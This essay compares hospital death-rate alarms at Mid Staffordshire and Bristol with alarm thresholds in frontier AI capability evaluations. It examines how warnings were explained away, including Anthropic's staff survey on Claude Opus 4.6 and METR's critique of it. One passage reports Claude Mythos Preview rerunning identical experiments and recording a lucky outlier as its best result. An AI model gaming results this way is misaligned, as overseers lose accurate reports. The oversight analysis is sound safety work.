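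The evidence puts the true share well below that. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), trained doctors reviewed deaths at 34 English trusts chosen at random from across the range of HSMRs. A death counted as avoidable if the reviewer thought it at least 50% likely that better care would have prevented it. The reviewers judged 3.6% of 3,400 deaths avoidable, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Common mortality measure doesn't reflect preventable hospital deaths*. With 3.6% in place of 6%, preventable deaths would explain less than 3% of the variation. The single-hospital study that cites Girling found that 8.4% of deaths were "possibly preventable", but reviewers often disagreed about individual cases and the true figure was probably lower.

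A high HSMR led to an investigation that found terrible care at Mid Staffordshire, but this one case shows little about the test. As Mohammed, Lilford and colleagues (2013) point out in *The findings of the Mid-Staffordshire Inquiry do not uphold the use of …*, hospitals with a high ratio get scrutiny and the others don't. Lilford and Pronovost suspected that equally close investigation would have found equally serious faults at other hospitals.

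### How good the replies are

The usual reply is that a high death rate is a reason to investigate, even though it doesn't prove poor care. The Health Foundation's *Hospital-wide mortality rates and measuring quality* (2013) puts this as "smoke alarm not smoke screen", though it also warns against concluding that Mid Staffordshire settled the debate. By the decision rule, investigating can be worthwhile even if only 9% of alarms are true, as long as missing a problem is more than about ten times as bad as investigating needlessly. The definition of a true alarm is also strict. On the same assumptions, about a quarter of flagged hospitals would be in the worst tenth for preventable deaths, and many people would want to know about those too.

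Lilford and Pronovost reply that "the investigation is itself a sanction". It stigmatises staff, encourages them to manipulate the figures, and tends to find faults because everyone expects it to. Whether 9% is good enough therefore seems to depend mainly on what happens after an alert. It is good enough if the alert leads to a few days of checking case notes, but not if it leads to a public inquiry. Nothing makes up for the missed cases, though, so a normal HSMR is no evidence that care is good.

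A stronger reply is that the criticism applies to death rates for whole hospitals, and much less to those for the narrow patient groups in the Imperial system. Lilford and Pronovost accept part of this, since they think death rates are informative for high-risk procedures that depend heavily on technical skill, such as heart surgery.

They prefer to check whether staff follow good practice, for instance whether patients get drugs to prevent blood clots before a hip replacement. A bad result then shows what to fix. Reviewing deaths one by one is less promising as a way to compare hospitals. The British government planned to rank hospitals using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, judged the method unsuitable, partly because reviewers can't reliably tell whether a death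 was avoidable. The numbers would also have been tiny, with only about 14 reviews for each of roughly 140 trusts. If 3.6% of deaths are avoidable, that is an average of half an avoidable death per trust.

Dilution is less of a problem for most AI evaluations, because they test the dangerous ability directly. It would be a bigger problem if a developer based its alarm on an average score across many tasks, only a few of which involved hacking or virology.

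### The suspension of heart surgery at Leeds

In late March 2013, Leeds General Infirmary suspended children's heart surgery after NHS England's medical director, Bruce Keogh, raised concerns based partly on early, incomplete figures that suggested a high death rate. Because the suspension came a day after the High Court had quashed a decision to end such surgery at Leeds, many local people suspected a political motive. Operations resumed in April after a review, within two weeks of the suspension.

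A decision to act at a probability of 2% or even 20% will usually turn out to have been unnecessary, so the resumption did not prove that the alarm had been a mistake, though critics treated it as proof. A better test is whether the evidence justified a short pause when Keogh raised the concern. Surgeons can delay some operations safely and other hospitals can take urgent cases, so a two-week pause does limited direct harm, while carrying on could have led to children's deaths. But missing data can make a sound unit look dangerous, and a few more days of checking might have corrected the figures. The pause also damaged trust considerably, partly because of its timing, so someone weighing only the direct harm would have underestimated F.

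### A margin for growth and weak elicitation

For AI, the alarm threshold also has to allow for what will happen after the test. Suppose a developer concludes that a model would reach its capability threshold at a 50% success rate on some test. The developer tests every three months and needs a month to put safeguards in place, and scores have been rising by 3 points a month. A model just below the alarm threshold today could gain 12 points before the safeguards are ready. Suppose also that, in the past, skilled attackers have gotten 8 points more out of a model than the developer's own testers have. The developer then needs to catch any model whose true success rate on its own test is 30% or more.

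The alert line needs a further margin for chance. With 200 trials, a model whose true rate is 30% will score below about 24% only 2.5% of the time, so the alert line should be at 24%. Hospital monitors allow for chance by moving the line up to protect sound hospitals, whereas the developer moves it down to guard against a missed alarm.

The calculation also shows where extra effort would do most good:

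| Change | Alert line |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| 800 trials instead of 200 | 27% |
| Monthly tests | 29% |
| Elicitation as good as attackers' | 31% |

A higher line means fewer false alerts for the same protection. Running more trials helps least, because it shrinks only the allowance for chance. The assumed progress of 3 points a month is the weakest part of the calculation, because progress can speed up. A developer that has seen one sudden jump should plan for another.

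### What a simulation shows about late detection

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* examines the same problem with a mathematical model. It puts danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and the true danger of new AI systems rises by one level per period. Evaluators see only the highest level that their tests have caught. If tests detect danger at a rate of k per level, the chance that they have revealed a crossing by the time the true level is m above the line is

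1 − e^(−km)

Strong tests have k = 2 in these examples and weak tests have k = 0.5. In two of the four cases, testing almost stops above level 6, as it might if nobody had paid for harder tests:

| Tests | Average delay in detecting the crossing | Chance of missing it altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 0.5 periods | Almost none |
| Weak throughout | 1.5 periods | Just under 10% |
| Strong, but few above level 6 | Just under 0.5 periods | About 10% |
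| Weak, and few above level 6 | 1.3 periods | 40% |

The average delay leaves out crossings that the tests never detect, so it can look better when the tests are worse. If the threshold is above the level at which testing becomes sparse, the chance of missing the crossing is over 80%, even with strong tests at lower levels.

The formula can also help in choosing a margin. If the alert line is m levels below the capability threshold, 1 − e^(−km) is the chance that the alert has sounded by the time a model reaches the threshold. For a 90% chance, strong tests need a margin of about 1.2 levels and weak tests need 4.6. A margin of 4.6 puts the alert line near the bottom of the scale, where almost every model would cross it, so lowering the line is a poor way to make up for weak tests.

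The paper's simulations also suggest that a developer that puts off building tests has to build more of them in less time, with less information about where on the scale to aim them. Competition can also lead developers to cut spending on new tests after a good start. Their estimates of danger are then accurate for a while but become inaccurate near the threshold, just when people have learned to trust them.

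These are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured k for a real set of tests. The model also assumes that tests never give false positives. Under that assumption, lowering the line does no harm, so the model can show what is lost by setting the line too high but not how low it should go.

### Why two levels are better than one

When there is only one threshold, a tiny difference can have large consequences. Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge once dropped from three stars to two in the national ratings because, of its 417 junior doctors, four too few had signed up to new working hours. A developer with only one threshold would have to either stop work at every hint of danger or ignore the hints.

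Using two lines, an alert line for extra testing and an alarm line for pausing, allows the response to match the evidence. Suppose a needless pause does 1 unit of harm, a needless round of extra testing does 0.1, and a missed danger does 50. By the decision rule, pausing is worthwhile above about a 2% probability of danger. Extra testing is worthwhile above about 0.2% (0.1/50.1), if it would reliably reveal the danger in time. The alert line can therefore be much lower than the alarm line. DeepMind's alert threshold works roughly this way, since reaching it leads to a wider assessment.

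This works only while an alert has minor consequences. If every alert delays a release or reaches the newspapers, it will be nearly as disruptive as an alarm, and the developer will want to raise the threshold. Lilford and Pronovost's complaint about hospital investigations suggests that this can easily happen.

### Who should decide what the errors cost

In a comment on Spiegelhalter and colleagues' paper, Nicholas Longford argued that the regulator should declare how much it would lose from each kind of mistake and derive its decisions from those losses. Andrew Gelman, another commentator, also wanted an approach based more directly on decisions and practical importance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues replied that any threshold reflects some such weighing, but that formalising it would be "a step too far" for the people they worked with.

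Their rules still reflect this weighing. When a trust had its own target and good scope to improve, the regulator marked it down for missing by 1 standard error. When the standard was just the national average, or the trust had less control over the result, the regulator marked it down only for missing by 2. In effect, it treated a false alarm as more unfair to a trust that could do little about its score.

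For AI, there is a strong reason to be explicit, because false alarms and missed alarms mostly harm different people. The developer bears most of the loss from a false alarm, through delay and lost sales, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a missed one. Suppose M is 50 times F but the developer would bear only a tenth of M. If it counted only its own losses, it would treat a missed alarm as five times as bad as a false one, and would act at a probability of 17% instead of 2%. It could choose that threshold in good faith. A regulator may lean toward a lower threshold, because people will blame it for a disaster but seldom for a useful model that came out late.

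In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors should be able to define an evaluation's measures and criteria, not just check the ones a company has chosen, and that companies should be prevented from shopping around for a favourable auditor. This would help with the technical parts of setting the threshold, such as the allowance for weak elicitation. But auditors have no special authority to decide how many months of delay are worth a given reduction in the risk of mass deaths. That is a political choice, so a legislature or an accountable regulator should set at least the rough ratio of M to F and leave auditors to turn it into test scores.

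Nobody can estimate M precisely, but a developer could still publish the ratio that its threshold implies. In the example, a threshold at 3 standard errors implies that a false alarm is about five times worse than a missed one. People can often tell that such a ratio is wrong even if they can't say how bad a catastrophe would be.

### What false alarms cost

The direct costs are the easiest to count. Bird noted that the English hospital regulator cost £68 million in its final year. By the standards the NHS uses to judge treatments, that sum should have bought about 3,500 years of healthy life, or nearly 10,000 if spent on prevention. She asked whether it had. For an AI developer, the equivalents are idle computers, staff time and the benefits users miss while they wait for the model.

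False alarms also change how people respond to the next alarm. The Imperial team set its limits high because it expected many false alarms to erode confidence in the system. This loss of confidence can add more than all the direct costs. In the example with 1,000 models, the test gives 40 true alarms and 24 false ones. If the false alarms lead staff to ignore half of the true ones, 20 more dangerous models get through. With M at 50 times F, those 20 misses cost as much as 1,000 false alarms.

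The wording of an alarm can also mislead people. Spiegelhalter headed the statistical team for the Bristol inquiry, which used the term "excess deaths" for the difference between observed and expected deaths. He now deeply regrets the term, because people so easily turn it into "needless deaths". An AI developer that publicly calls a model "dangerous" every time a score crosses an alert line will probably be misunderstood in the same way. It would do better to state how likely it thinks the model is to be dangerous, given the score.

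## How valid warnings were explained away at Bristol and Mid Staffordshire

In two English hospital scandals, officials had correct warnings about death rates long before anyone acted on them. The first was at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The Bristol inquiry, which reported in 2001, estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under the age of one died after open-heart surgery there than at a typical unit.

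The Department of Health had some of the evidence. According to the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), chaired by Robert Francis, a specialist report for one of the department's advisory groups contained information about Bristol's poor results. An anaesthetist also gave one of the department's medical officers an envelope of surgical data. But the department left problems with clinical care to the district or hospital concerned, and the Bristol inquiry concluded that it was unclear who was responsible for monitoring results.

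Brian Jarman, a doctor and professor at Imperial College who sat on the Bristol panel, thought statistics could have exposed the problem sooner. He had already developed the HSMR, but in 1999 the health secretary refused to let him publish it with hospitals' names, and the government relented only the next year. Jarman founded the Imperial unit that later sent the monthly alerts, and a separate company, Dr Foster Intelligence, published the ratios in an annual guide. By 2007 the NHS therefore had the kind of warning system Bristol had lacked.

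### A ratio of 127

The Mid Staffordshire trust ran hospitals in Stafford and Cannock, serving about 320,000 people. On 24 April 2007 the Daily Telegraph published Dr Foster's guide, which listed the trust among the worst in the country. Some accounts give the trust's HSMR as 127 and others as 125 because the guide included both figures, 127 for the year 2005/06 and 125 for the three years from 2003 to 2006 (Healthcare Commission, *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust*, 2009).

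The trust had expected 114, the figure Dr Foster's own monitoring software had shown for 2005/06 a few weeks earlier. Before publishing, Dr Foster had recalculated the national average and changed its method to take more account of patients' other illnesses, a change that could penalise trusts that recorded those illnesses poorly. The company later apologised for handling the change badly. Managers had an understandable reason to distrust the published figure because it had jumped so suddenly.

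But 114 was already a warning, because with about 880 deaths a year it is nearly 4 standard errors above 100 if only chance is at work. Jarman later recalculated the figure for the same year as 124 and then 117, and his revised figures put the trust above 100 in every year since 1996/97.

### The search for coding errors

Six days after publication, a senior doctor told the trust's executives that the poor figures were thought to be related to clinical coding. The trust planned to recheck the codes of every patient who had died in 2006/07. By June, staff had rechecked the codes for 15 deaths in the two groups with the highest ratios, fainting and abdominal pain, and had changed the diagnosis in 12. They didn't assess the care these patients had received.

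The board also received a more reassuring comparison, in which about 1.3% of the trust's patients had died in 2006/07, below the national range of 1.5% to 3% published by CHKS, a company that sold rival hospital statistics. The minutes recorded "no obvious major underlying problems". The trust was also not an outlier on CHKS's own mortality benchmark, according to Digital Health's *Indicators and placards* (2013).

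Six of the ten worst trusts in the guide were in the West Midlands, where the Strategic Health Authority managed the NHS. The authority met the trusts, accepted Mid Staffordshire's account and commissioned Richard Lilford and Mohammed Mohammed of Birmingham University to study the ratio. Meanwhile, Mid Staffordshire was applying for foundation status, which would free it from the authority's supervision. According to the minutes of Monitor, the regulator deciding on the application, an official from the authority told it in October 2007 that there were no concerns about quality. The official later doubted that he would have put it that way.

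### The alerts and the decision to investigate

By then, more specific warnings had started to arrive. The Healthcare Commission, then the national hospital regulator, counted 11 alerts between July 2007 and November 2008, six from Imperial and five from its own analysis. Seven arrived before the investigation began and four after. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry counts eight from Imperial because it includes alerts up to 2010.

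The trust never answered the regulator's letter about one of the early alerts, which was for deaths from aneurysms. Its other replies had too little detail to support its claim that coding was to blame. In January 2008 the regulator reviewed all its information on the trust and wrote to ask for more, four days before the trust became a foundation trust.

Patients' families had been complaining for much longer. Some had formed a campaign group, Cure the NHS, before the regulator announced an investigation in March 2008. An unnamed expert told Digital Health that statistics had not alerted the regulators at all: "it was the 120 people standing at the gate with placards". Francis gave the death rates part of the credit but thought the families' persistence mattered more. By the regulator's own account, it started asking questions because of the alerts, and its reasons for investigating included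 local concern about care, the high emergency death rate and the trust's inadequate explanations.

After the announcement, the trust's chief executive, Martin Yeates, still blamed coding and said there was "no cause for immediate alarm" (Whitfield, 2009, *Data blindness*).

### What investigators found on the wards

The regulator's team interviewed more than 300 people and reviewed the notes of over 30 patients who had died. Receptionists with no clinical training made the first assessment of patients in the emergency department. Nurses on the emergency assessment unit had not learned to read the heart monitors, which were sometimes switched off. Patients who broke a hip on a Friday might wait until Monday or Tuesday for surgery, going without food and drink for many hours on several days. After 9pm, the most senior surgical doctor in the hospital could be quite inexperienced.

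Relatives described patients lying in soiled sheets for hours and call bells that nobody answered. Of the 103 patients and relatives who contacted the regulator, 99 were critical. They were not a random sample, but observations and case notes supported many of their complaints. Whitfield cites an internal audit that found that 55% of patients on one 38-bed ward had pressure sores, although only four had arrived with any pressure damage.

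Staff shortages explain much of this. The trust had set out to save £10 million in 2006/07 and cut more than 150 posts. Its own review the following autumn found that it was short of the equivalent of 120 full-time nurses.

A first inquiry under Francis heard from 966 people, some of whom also praised the care. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Inquiry's *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010) records accounts of a patient who could not "speak highly enough" of his care, and of another whom a nurse told to soil himself because she was too busy to bring a bedpan. The inquiry did not check these accounts. But a hospital can care well for many patients and still have a dangerous emergency service, which helps explain why people who knew the hospital disagreed about it so strongly.

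### The dispute over excess deaths

Newspapers reported that between 400 and 1,200 patients had died needlessly. According to Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* (2013), the regulator had removed this range from its report before publication for fear that the public would misunderstand it, but someone leaked it.

The difference between observed and expected deaths depends heavily on the method. For the three years from April 2005, Jarman's first table gives an excess of 492 deaths, and his revised table gives 400. The regulator's ratios for adult emergency patients, applied to the deaths it listed, imply about 850:

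| Year | Emergency deaths | Ratio | Implied excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 1,078 | 145 | 335 |
| 2006/07 | 1,033 | 137 | 279 |
| 2007/08 | 1,093 | 127 | 232 |

None of these totals is a count of avoidable deaths. Some of the excess may come from illnesses that staff failed to record, but the expected number is based on average care, and average hospitals also have avoidable deaths. At Hogan and colleagues' rate of 3.6%, a trust of this size with an HSMR of exactly 100 would still have about 100 avoidable deaths in three years. So the true number of avoidable deaths at Mid Staffordshire could be lower or higher than the excess. Jarman himself objected to the "excess deaths" figure and said only an expert review of case notes could show which deaths were avoidable. Francis considered it unsafe to infer any number from the ratios.

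This uncertainty was a good reason to reject the headlines, but not to doubt that something was wrong. A regulator doesn't need to know how many deaths were avoidable before checking whether any were.

### Blaming the data

The trust was right that its coding was bad. A CHKS report in early 2007 found inaccurate codes and unrecorded illnesses in a department whose manager was on long-term sick leave. Auditors later checked 300 episodes of care from the summer of 2007 and found that only 72% of main diagnoses and 60% of secondary diagnoses were coded correctly. But correcting all the errors would have moved only 7% of episodes into a different treatment group, compared with 9.4% nationally. The regulator used these groups to adjust its own ratio. The audit covered areas such as eye surgery and children's medicine, so it is a limited guide to the coding of emergency patients.

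The trust could have tested the coding explanation with death rates that don't use diagnosis codes. The Healthcare Commission later made this comparison for adult emergency admissions:

| Year | Mid Staffordshire | Other general hospital trusts |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| 2006/07 | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| 2007/08 | 8.1% | 5.3% |

The gap was also large among patients over 75 (16.2% against 12.7% in the first year), which makes it less likely that the trust's patients were just older or sicker. Missing codes for other illnesses could not have caused the gap.

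Another test was to check which diagnosis groups the deaths moved to after recoding. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, who led the regulator's surveillance team, pointed out that "these patients are dying of something". In June 2007 the trust stopped its coders from using abdominal pain as a diagnosis on discharge. For the whole of 2007/08, its monitoring software showed no deaths among 976 unplanned admissions in that group, against about four expected. Moving deaths to other categories had cleared that warning, but across all groups there were still 934 deaths against 807 expected, an excess of 16%, and deaths from blood poisoning were 71% above expectation.

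The trust set up a group of doctors to carry out the most direct test, which was to read the case notes and judge the care, but the group had no clear standards. It reviewed 35 deaths from two weeks in October 2007 and judged 34 of them "predictable". The regulator's experts re-examined eight of the cases, seven of which the group had called predictable. They agreed about only two, and found some substandard care in all eight. One file contained a complaint that the patient had spent four hours in a soiled bed, yet the trust's doctors had recorded no problem with care. A useful review needed outside doctors and criteria set in advance.

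The board should have been worried even if the coding explanation was correct. If the records were bad enough to make deaths falsely appear a quarter higher than expected, the trust had little idea how its patients were doing.

### Choosing another benchmark

The unadjusted death rate that reassured the board mixed emergencies with planned admissions. Suppose 80 of a hospital's 1,000 emergency patients die, which is 8%. If it also treats 3,000 day patients and all of them survive, its overall rate is 2%, well within the CHKS range. Separating emergencies from planned admissions would have exposed the problem. Jarman also thought that the trust had miscalculated its rate as 1.3% when it should have been 1.9%.

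The trust kept using the comparison anyway. Yeates wrote to the regional authority in July that Dr Foster had "confirmed" the trust's position at the low end of the national range. Dr Foster had only supplied the unadjusted figure. Its research director, Roger Taylor, later called the trust's use of it an "extreme misuse", but accepted that the company hadn't explicitly warned the trust against it.

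The regional authority's analysts used a different benchmark, the region's general death rate. They estimated that the guide implied about 2,000 excess hospital deaths a year in the West Midlands, or 3% of all deaths there, and argued that an excess that large should show up in the general death rate, which it didn't. This was a reasonable objection to the regional total, but it couldn't rule out excess deaths at an individual trust. Mid Staffordshire's share of the excess was about 190 deaths a year, less than the chance variation of about 260 in the region's roughly 67,000 annual deaths.

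The CHKS benchmark is harder to dismiss, since it also adjusted for risk. When two adjusted measures disagree, it helps to find out which patients and adjustments cause the difference. CHKS, the trust's own consultants, had also chosen nine similar trusts for comparison. From April 2005 to March 2008, Mid Staffordshire's emergency death rate was above that group's average in every quarter for patients under 75, and in all but one quarter for older patients.

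### Disputing the method

Lilford and Mohammed delivered their report in June 2008, four months late and three months into the regulator's investigation. They called the HSMR "not fit for purpose" and found little evidence that a high ratio was systematically linked to poor care. They concluded that poor coding had "seriously undermined" the ratio at Mid Staffordshire and one other trust, and that hospitals had higher ratios where dying people received less care in the community. Their most serious objection was that the method gives a recorded risk factor the same weight at every hospital, although its meaning can differ between them.

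These were serious arguments from respected researchers, and the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry did not try to settle them. But the part of the study that could have shown whether patients were safe was small and unfinished. The team could not recruit enough nurses to collect the data. For conditions chosen in advance, the team measured steps in treatment, such as whether stroke patients had brain scans. At Mid Staffordshire, the ratios for the two conditions it tested were only 109 and 113. The team did not examine the groups with the trust's highest ratios, where poor care was most likely to show.

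In August 2007, Dr Foster gave the authority a comparison showing how much Mid Staffordshire's ratio depended on the disputed method. The ratio was 127 by the usual method, 116 when calculated from patients' last admissions, and 120 when it included all deaths within 30 days of admission. The last figure is especially relevant to the argument about care for the dying, because it includes patients who died at home or in a hospice after leaving the hospital. All three methods used much the same records, so their agreement didn't rule out coding errors.

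The other test was to investigate the care while the argument continued. Francis compared the authority to the owner of a nuclear power station who hears of a possible radiation leak and tries to discredit the informant before checking the plant. The comparison is a little harsh, since the authority did question the trusts and commission some review of care. But its director of performance later accepted that it should have looked at basic standards at all five trusts it had met.

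### Answering each alert alone

Most of the early alerts had a plausible innocent explanation. The regulator thought that staff might have miscoded some bowel operations, that an alert for abdominal infections might have counted some patients twice, and that results for epilepsy had since improved. The numbers were small, and for two of Imperial's four alerts in 2007 the 95% interval for the ratio included 100. Someone who considered each alert separately could reasonably have closed nearly all of them.

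Imperial's four alerts in 2007 were suspicious but not conclusive by themselves. Imperial monitored 119 groups of patients at the time, and the highest false alarm probability listed for any of the four alerts was 0.5%. If the chart for each group had that chance of a false alarm in a year, a sound trust would get about 0.6 false alerts a year, and four or more about once in 300 years. With around 160 trusts, that would still happen somewhere every two years or so. The regulator also had three alerts of its own, and it calculated that the chance of so many alerts at one trust all being false was below one in 1,000. Alerts based on overlapping records are not fully independent, so the true probability may be higher.

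Evidence from other sources was more valuable because it didn't share the coding problem. In a 2006 survey, only 27% of the trust's staff said they would be happy to be treated there, compared with 42% nationally. In the national inpatient survey, the trust was among the worst fifth on 3 questions in 2005, 13 of 58 in 2006 and 39 of 62 in 2007. Lilford and Mohammed found above-average scores in the patient surveys they used, but the trend in the national inpatient survey was clear enough to justify a visit.

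The board made a similar mistake with complaints. Managers grouped them under headings such as "communication", so directors never saw that patients were repeatedly describing the same failures. When relatives complained, the trust often responded by quoting its general ratings, according to Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010).

### Assuming that someone else is responsible

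At Bristol, nobody clearly had the job of monitoring results. At Mid Staffordshire, several organisations had some responsibility, and each was reassured by another. The local primary care trust, which paid for patients' treatment, relied on the regional authority. The authority relied on the trust's assurances and didn't check that the trust was carrying out the audits it had promised. One of the authority's directors was not unduly worried, partly because local politicians had not raised any problems.

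Organisations also failed to share information. The regulator planned to tell the authority about its alerts at a meeting in November 2007, but the meeting was cancelled and the authority didn't hear of them until late January. The authority never told Monitor about the high HSMR, and its chief executive later pointed out that the figure was already public. Dr Foster felt unable to demand answers because it was only a company, and Taylor imagined the authority replying, "Who are you to ask us these questions?"

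Each organisation could have tested its confidence by asking what anyone had checked directly, such as whether an outside doctor had read the notes or anyone had visited the emergency department without warning. When the primary care trust finally made an unannounced visit in April 2008, it found several problems and pressed the hospital to deal with short staffing and weak clinical leadership. The regulator visited the emergency department in May and was worried enough to call an urgent meeting with the chief executive.

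### Whether the ratio was right by luck

Care at Mid Staffordshire was terrible, but a critic can still think that the HSMR was right by luck. An unreliable test will sometimes flag a bad hospital, and Mohammed, Lilford and colleagues pointed out that hospitals with lower ratios escaped the same scrutiny. George Eliot and Burton, two other trusts in the region, had even higher ratios for 2005/06, at 143 and 130. At George Eliot, reviewers read the notes of 231 patients who had died despite a low expected risk. They found problems that might have contributed to the death in 30% of cases and problems that had caused it in another 3%. These figures can't show whether care was worse there than at hospitals with low ratios, because no such hospital had an equivalent review, and the researchers saw room for improvement at every hospital they studied.

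The pattern of deaths at Mid Staffordshire is the best evidence that its high mortality was not due to luck. The regulator's mortality ratio was between 127 and 145 for emergency patients but between 85 and 107 for planned admissions, and investigators found failures in emergency care. However, they concentrated on emergency care because of those figures, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. A fair test would need equally close inspections of hospitals with average ratios.

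The answer affects how much weight a high ratio deserves at the next hospital. It doesn't excuse the response in 2007, because the trust could have asked outside doctors to read a few dozen sets of case notes without settling the argument about the statistic.

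## How warnings in AI evaluations have been reinterpreted

A model can cross the alarm threshold on a test without having the dangerous capability, so developers often have good reason to look for another explanation of a high score. Managers at Mid Staffordshire also had an explanation for their hospital's warning signs, and it was partly true. An explanation deserves more trust if the developer settled on it before seeing the score, if somebody tested it, and if the developer would have examined a reassuring score just as closely. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which publishes enough detail for outsiders to dispute its explanations.

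### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", a capability threshold it called AI R&D-4. It had built automated tests to rule this out. A low score would show that a model was not there yet, while a high score would only call for a closer look. These are some of the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model:

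| Test | Line | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Small research projects, weighted average | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Speeding up low-level code, best run | 100× | 190× |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% |

With an experimental set of tools, the speedup on the low-level code rose to 427×. Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300×.

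Passing these lines didn't show that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, because Anthropic had defined them beforehand as rule-out lines. But the tests could no longer rule that ability out either, so Anthropic relied on much softer evidence, chiefly a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

The survey asked 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent). Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted only the five people in the last two groups. Several had given inconsistent answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or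 become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

This explanation is plausible, because someone who doubts that a model can manage a week's work with help can't consistently think it could replace a researcher. But the "unlikely" answers could have been checked for consistency too. Staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, and an answer of "unlikely" from anyone near the top of that range would also have been worth following up.

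Following up only on the worrying answers can lower the count but never raise it. Suppose 4 of the 16 respondents think the model meets the threshold, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Then three of the four answer yes, and so do three of the other 12, for a total of six. Following up with those six would correct the three mistaken yes answers but miss the one mistaken no, so the final count would be three instead of four. Following up with all 16 would give the correct count.

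Anthropic also hadn't set a cutoff for the survey. It wrote that if a model had crossed the threshold, it would expect "many affirmative responses" across most or all parts of the company. It is unclear whether five out of 16 counts as many, and that would have been easier to decide before the results came in.

The stakes of this decision were fairly low, though. A model over the threshold needed a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had, plus a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic said the model was in a "gray zone" and committed to publishing such a case anyway. Reading the survey favourably therefore saved the company little work, which makes it less likely that Anthropic was deliberately trying to avoid the threshold.

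### What METR made of it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, used the survey as a main reason to rate the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". It omitted the earlier explanation about the five and stated only that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

That sentence was wrong, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering something different, but a missing answer shouldn't be counted as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't answer.

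METR graded each problem by how much it mattered:

| Problem with the survey | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "below 50%" | Significant |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their work poorly | Significant |
| The report counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers | Minor |
| The title and wording suggested the expected answer | Minor |
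| Only 16 people responded | Minor |

METR was right to worry more about the answer options than the selective follow-up, even though the follow-up looks worst from outside. The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50%, so the survey would have given the same unanimous result if all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance. A developer that ought to act at a probability of 2% can't rely on such a survey. METR suggested adding an option for "below 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

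The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. It also asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but the risk report left out the word "modest". The omission matters because an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's score on the low-level code.

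METR's other main objection was to the threshold itself. AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for instance by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. Ruling out full automation therefore doesn't rule out the danger Anthropic described.

METR had no reason to think that the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on the five, although it had seen only summaries of them. It also agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a risky field of research. If METR had had only the report to go on, it would probably have disagreed with the rating.

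The conclusion was probably right, but the published argument didn't establish it. At Mid Staffordshire, by contrast, later evidence contradicted the explanations given for the warning. But months of uneventful use can't help a developer decide whether to release a model, because that evidence arrives only after the release. When a weak argument for ruling out a danger happens to reach the correct conclusion, people also have little reason to improve the method before the next model.

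METR (2026) published the original review in May together with an updated one. The updated review left out the miscounted answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text, and METR recommended that readers use the original. METR wasn't fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR wants the company to be able only to redact sensitive information in future.

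### The next survey and the new threshold

Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, got a similar response in April. One of 18 staff thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on the scaffolding. Those five were 28% of the sample, compared with 31% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had with the five respondents for Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold one this time.

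Publishing the raw numbers was still an improvement on reporting zero. Anthropic then described the survey as consistent with the model not being a drop-in researcher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objected that Anthropic should have asked whether the results ruled out the model being one, and that five positive answers out of 18 do not rule it out.

Anthropic's main argument was that it had used Mythos Preview heavily and that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. It gave examples of the model's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a lucky timing, and then recorded an outlier as its new best. That is poor research practice and a version of the selective rerun that lets developers hide alerts. But Anthropic found the examples by searching reports of problems, so they don't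 show how often the model succeeds.

By this time a new policy had replaced the threshold. In February Anthropic had expected, "with high probability", that models could soon cross the old one. The new policy's test for automated research was whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Both are much harder than replacing one junior researcher, which was the old threshold.

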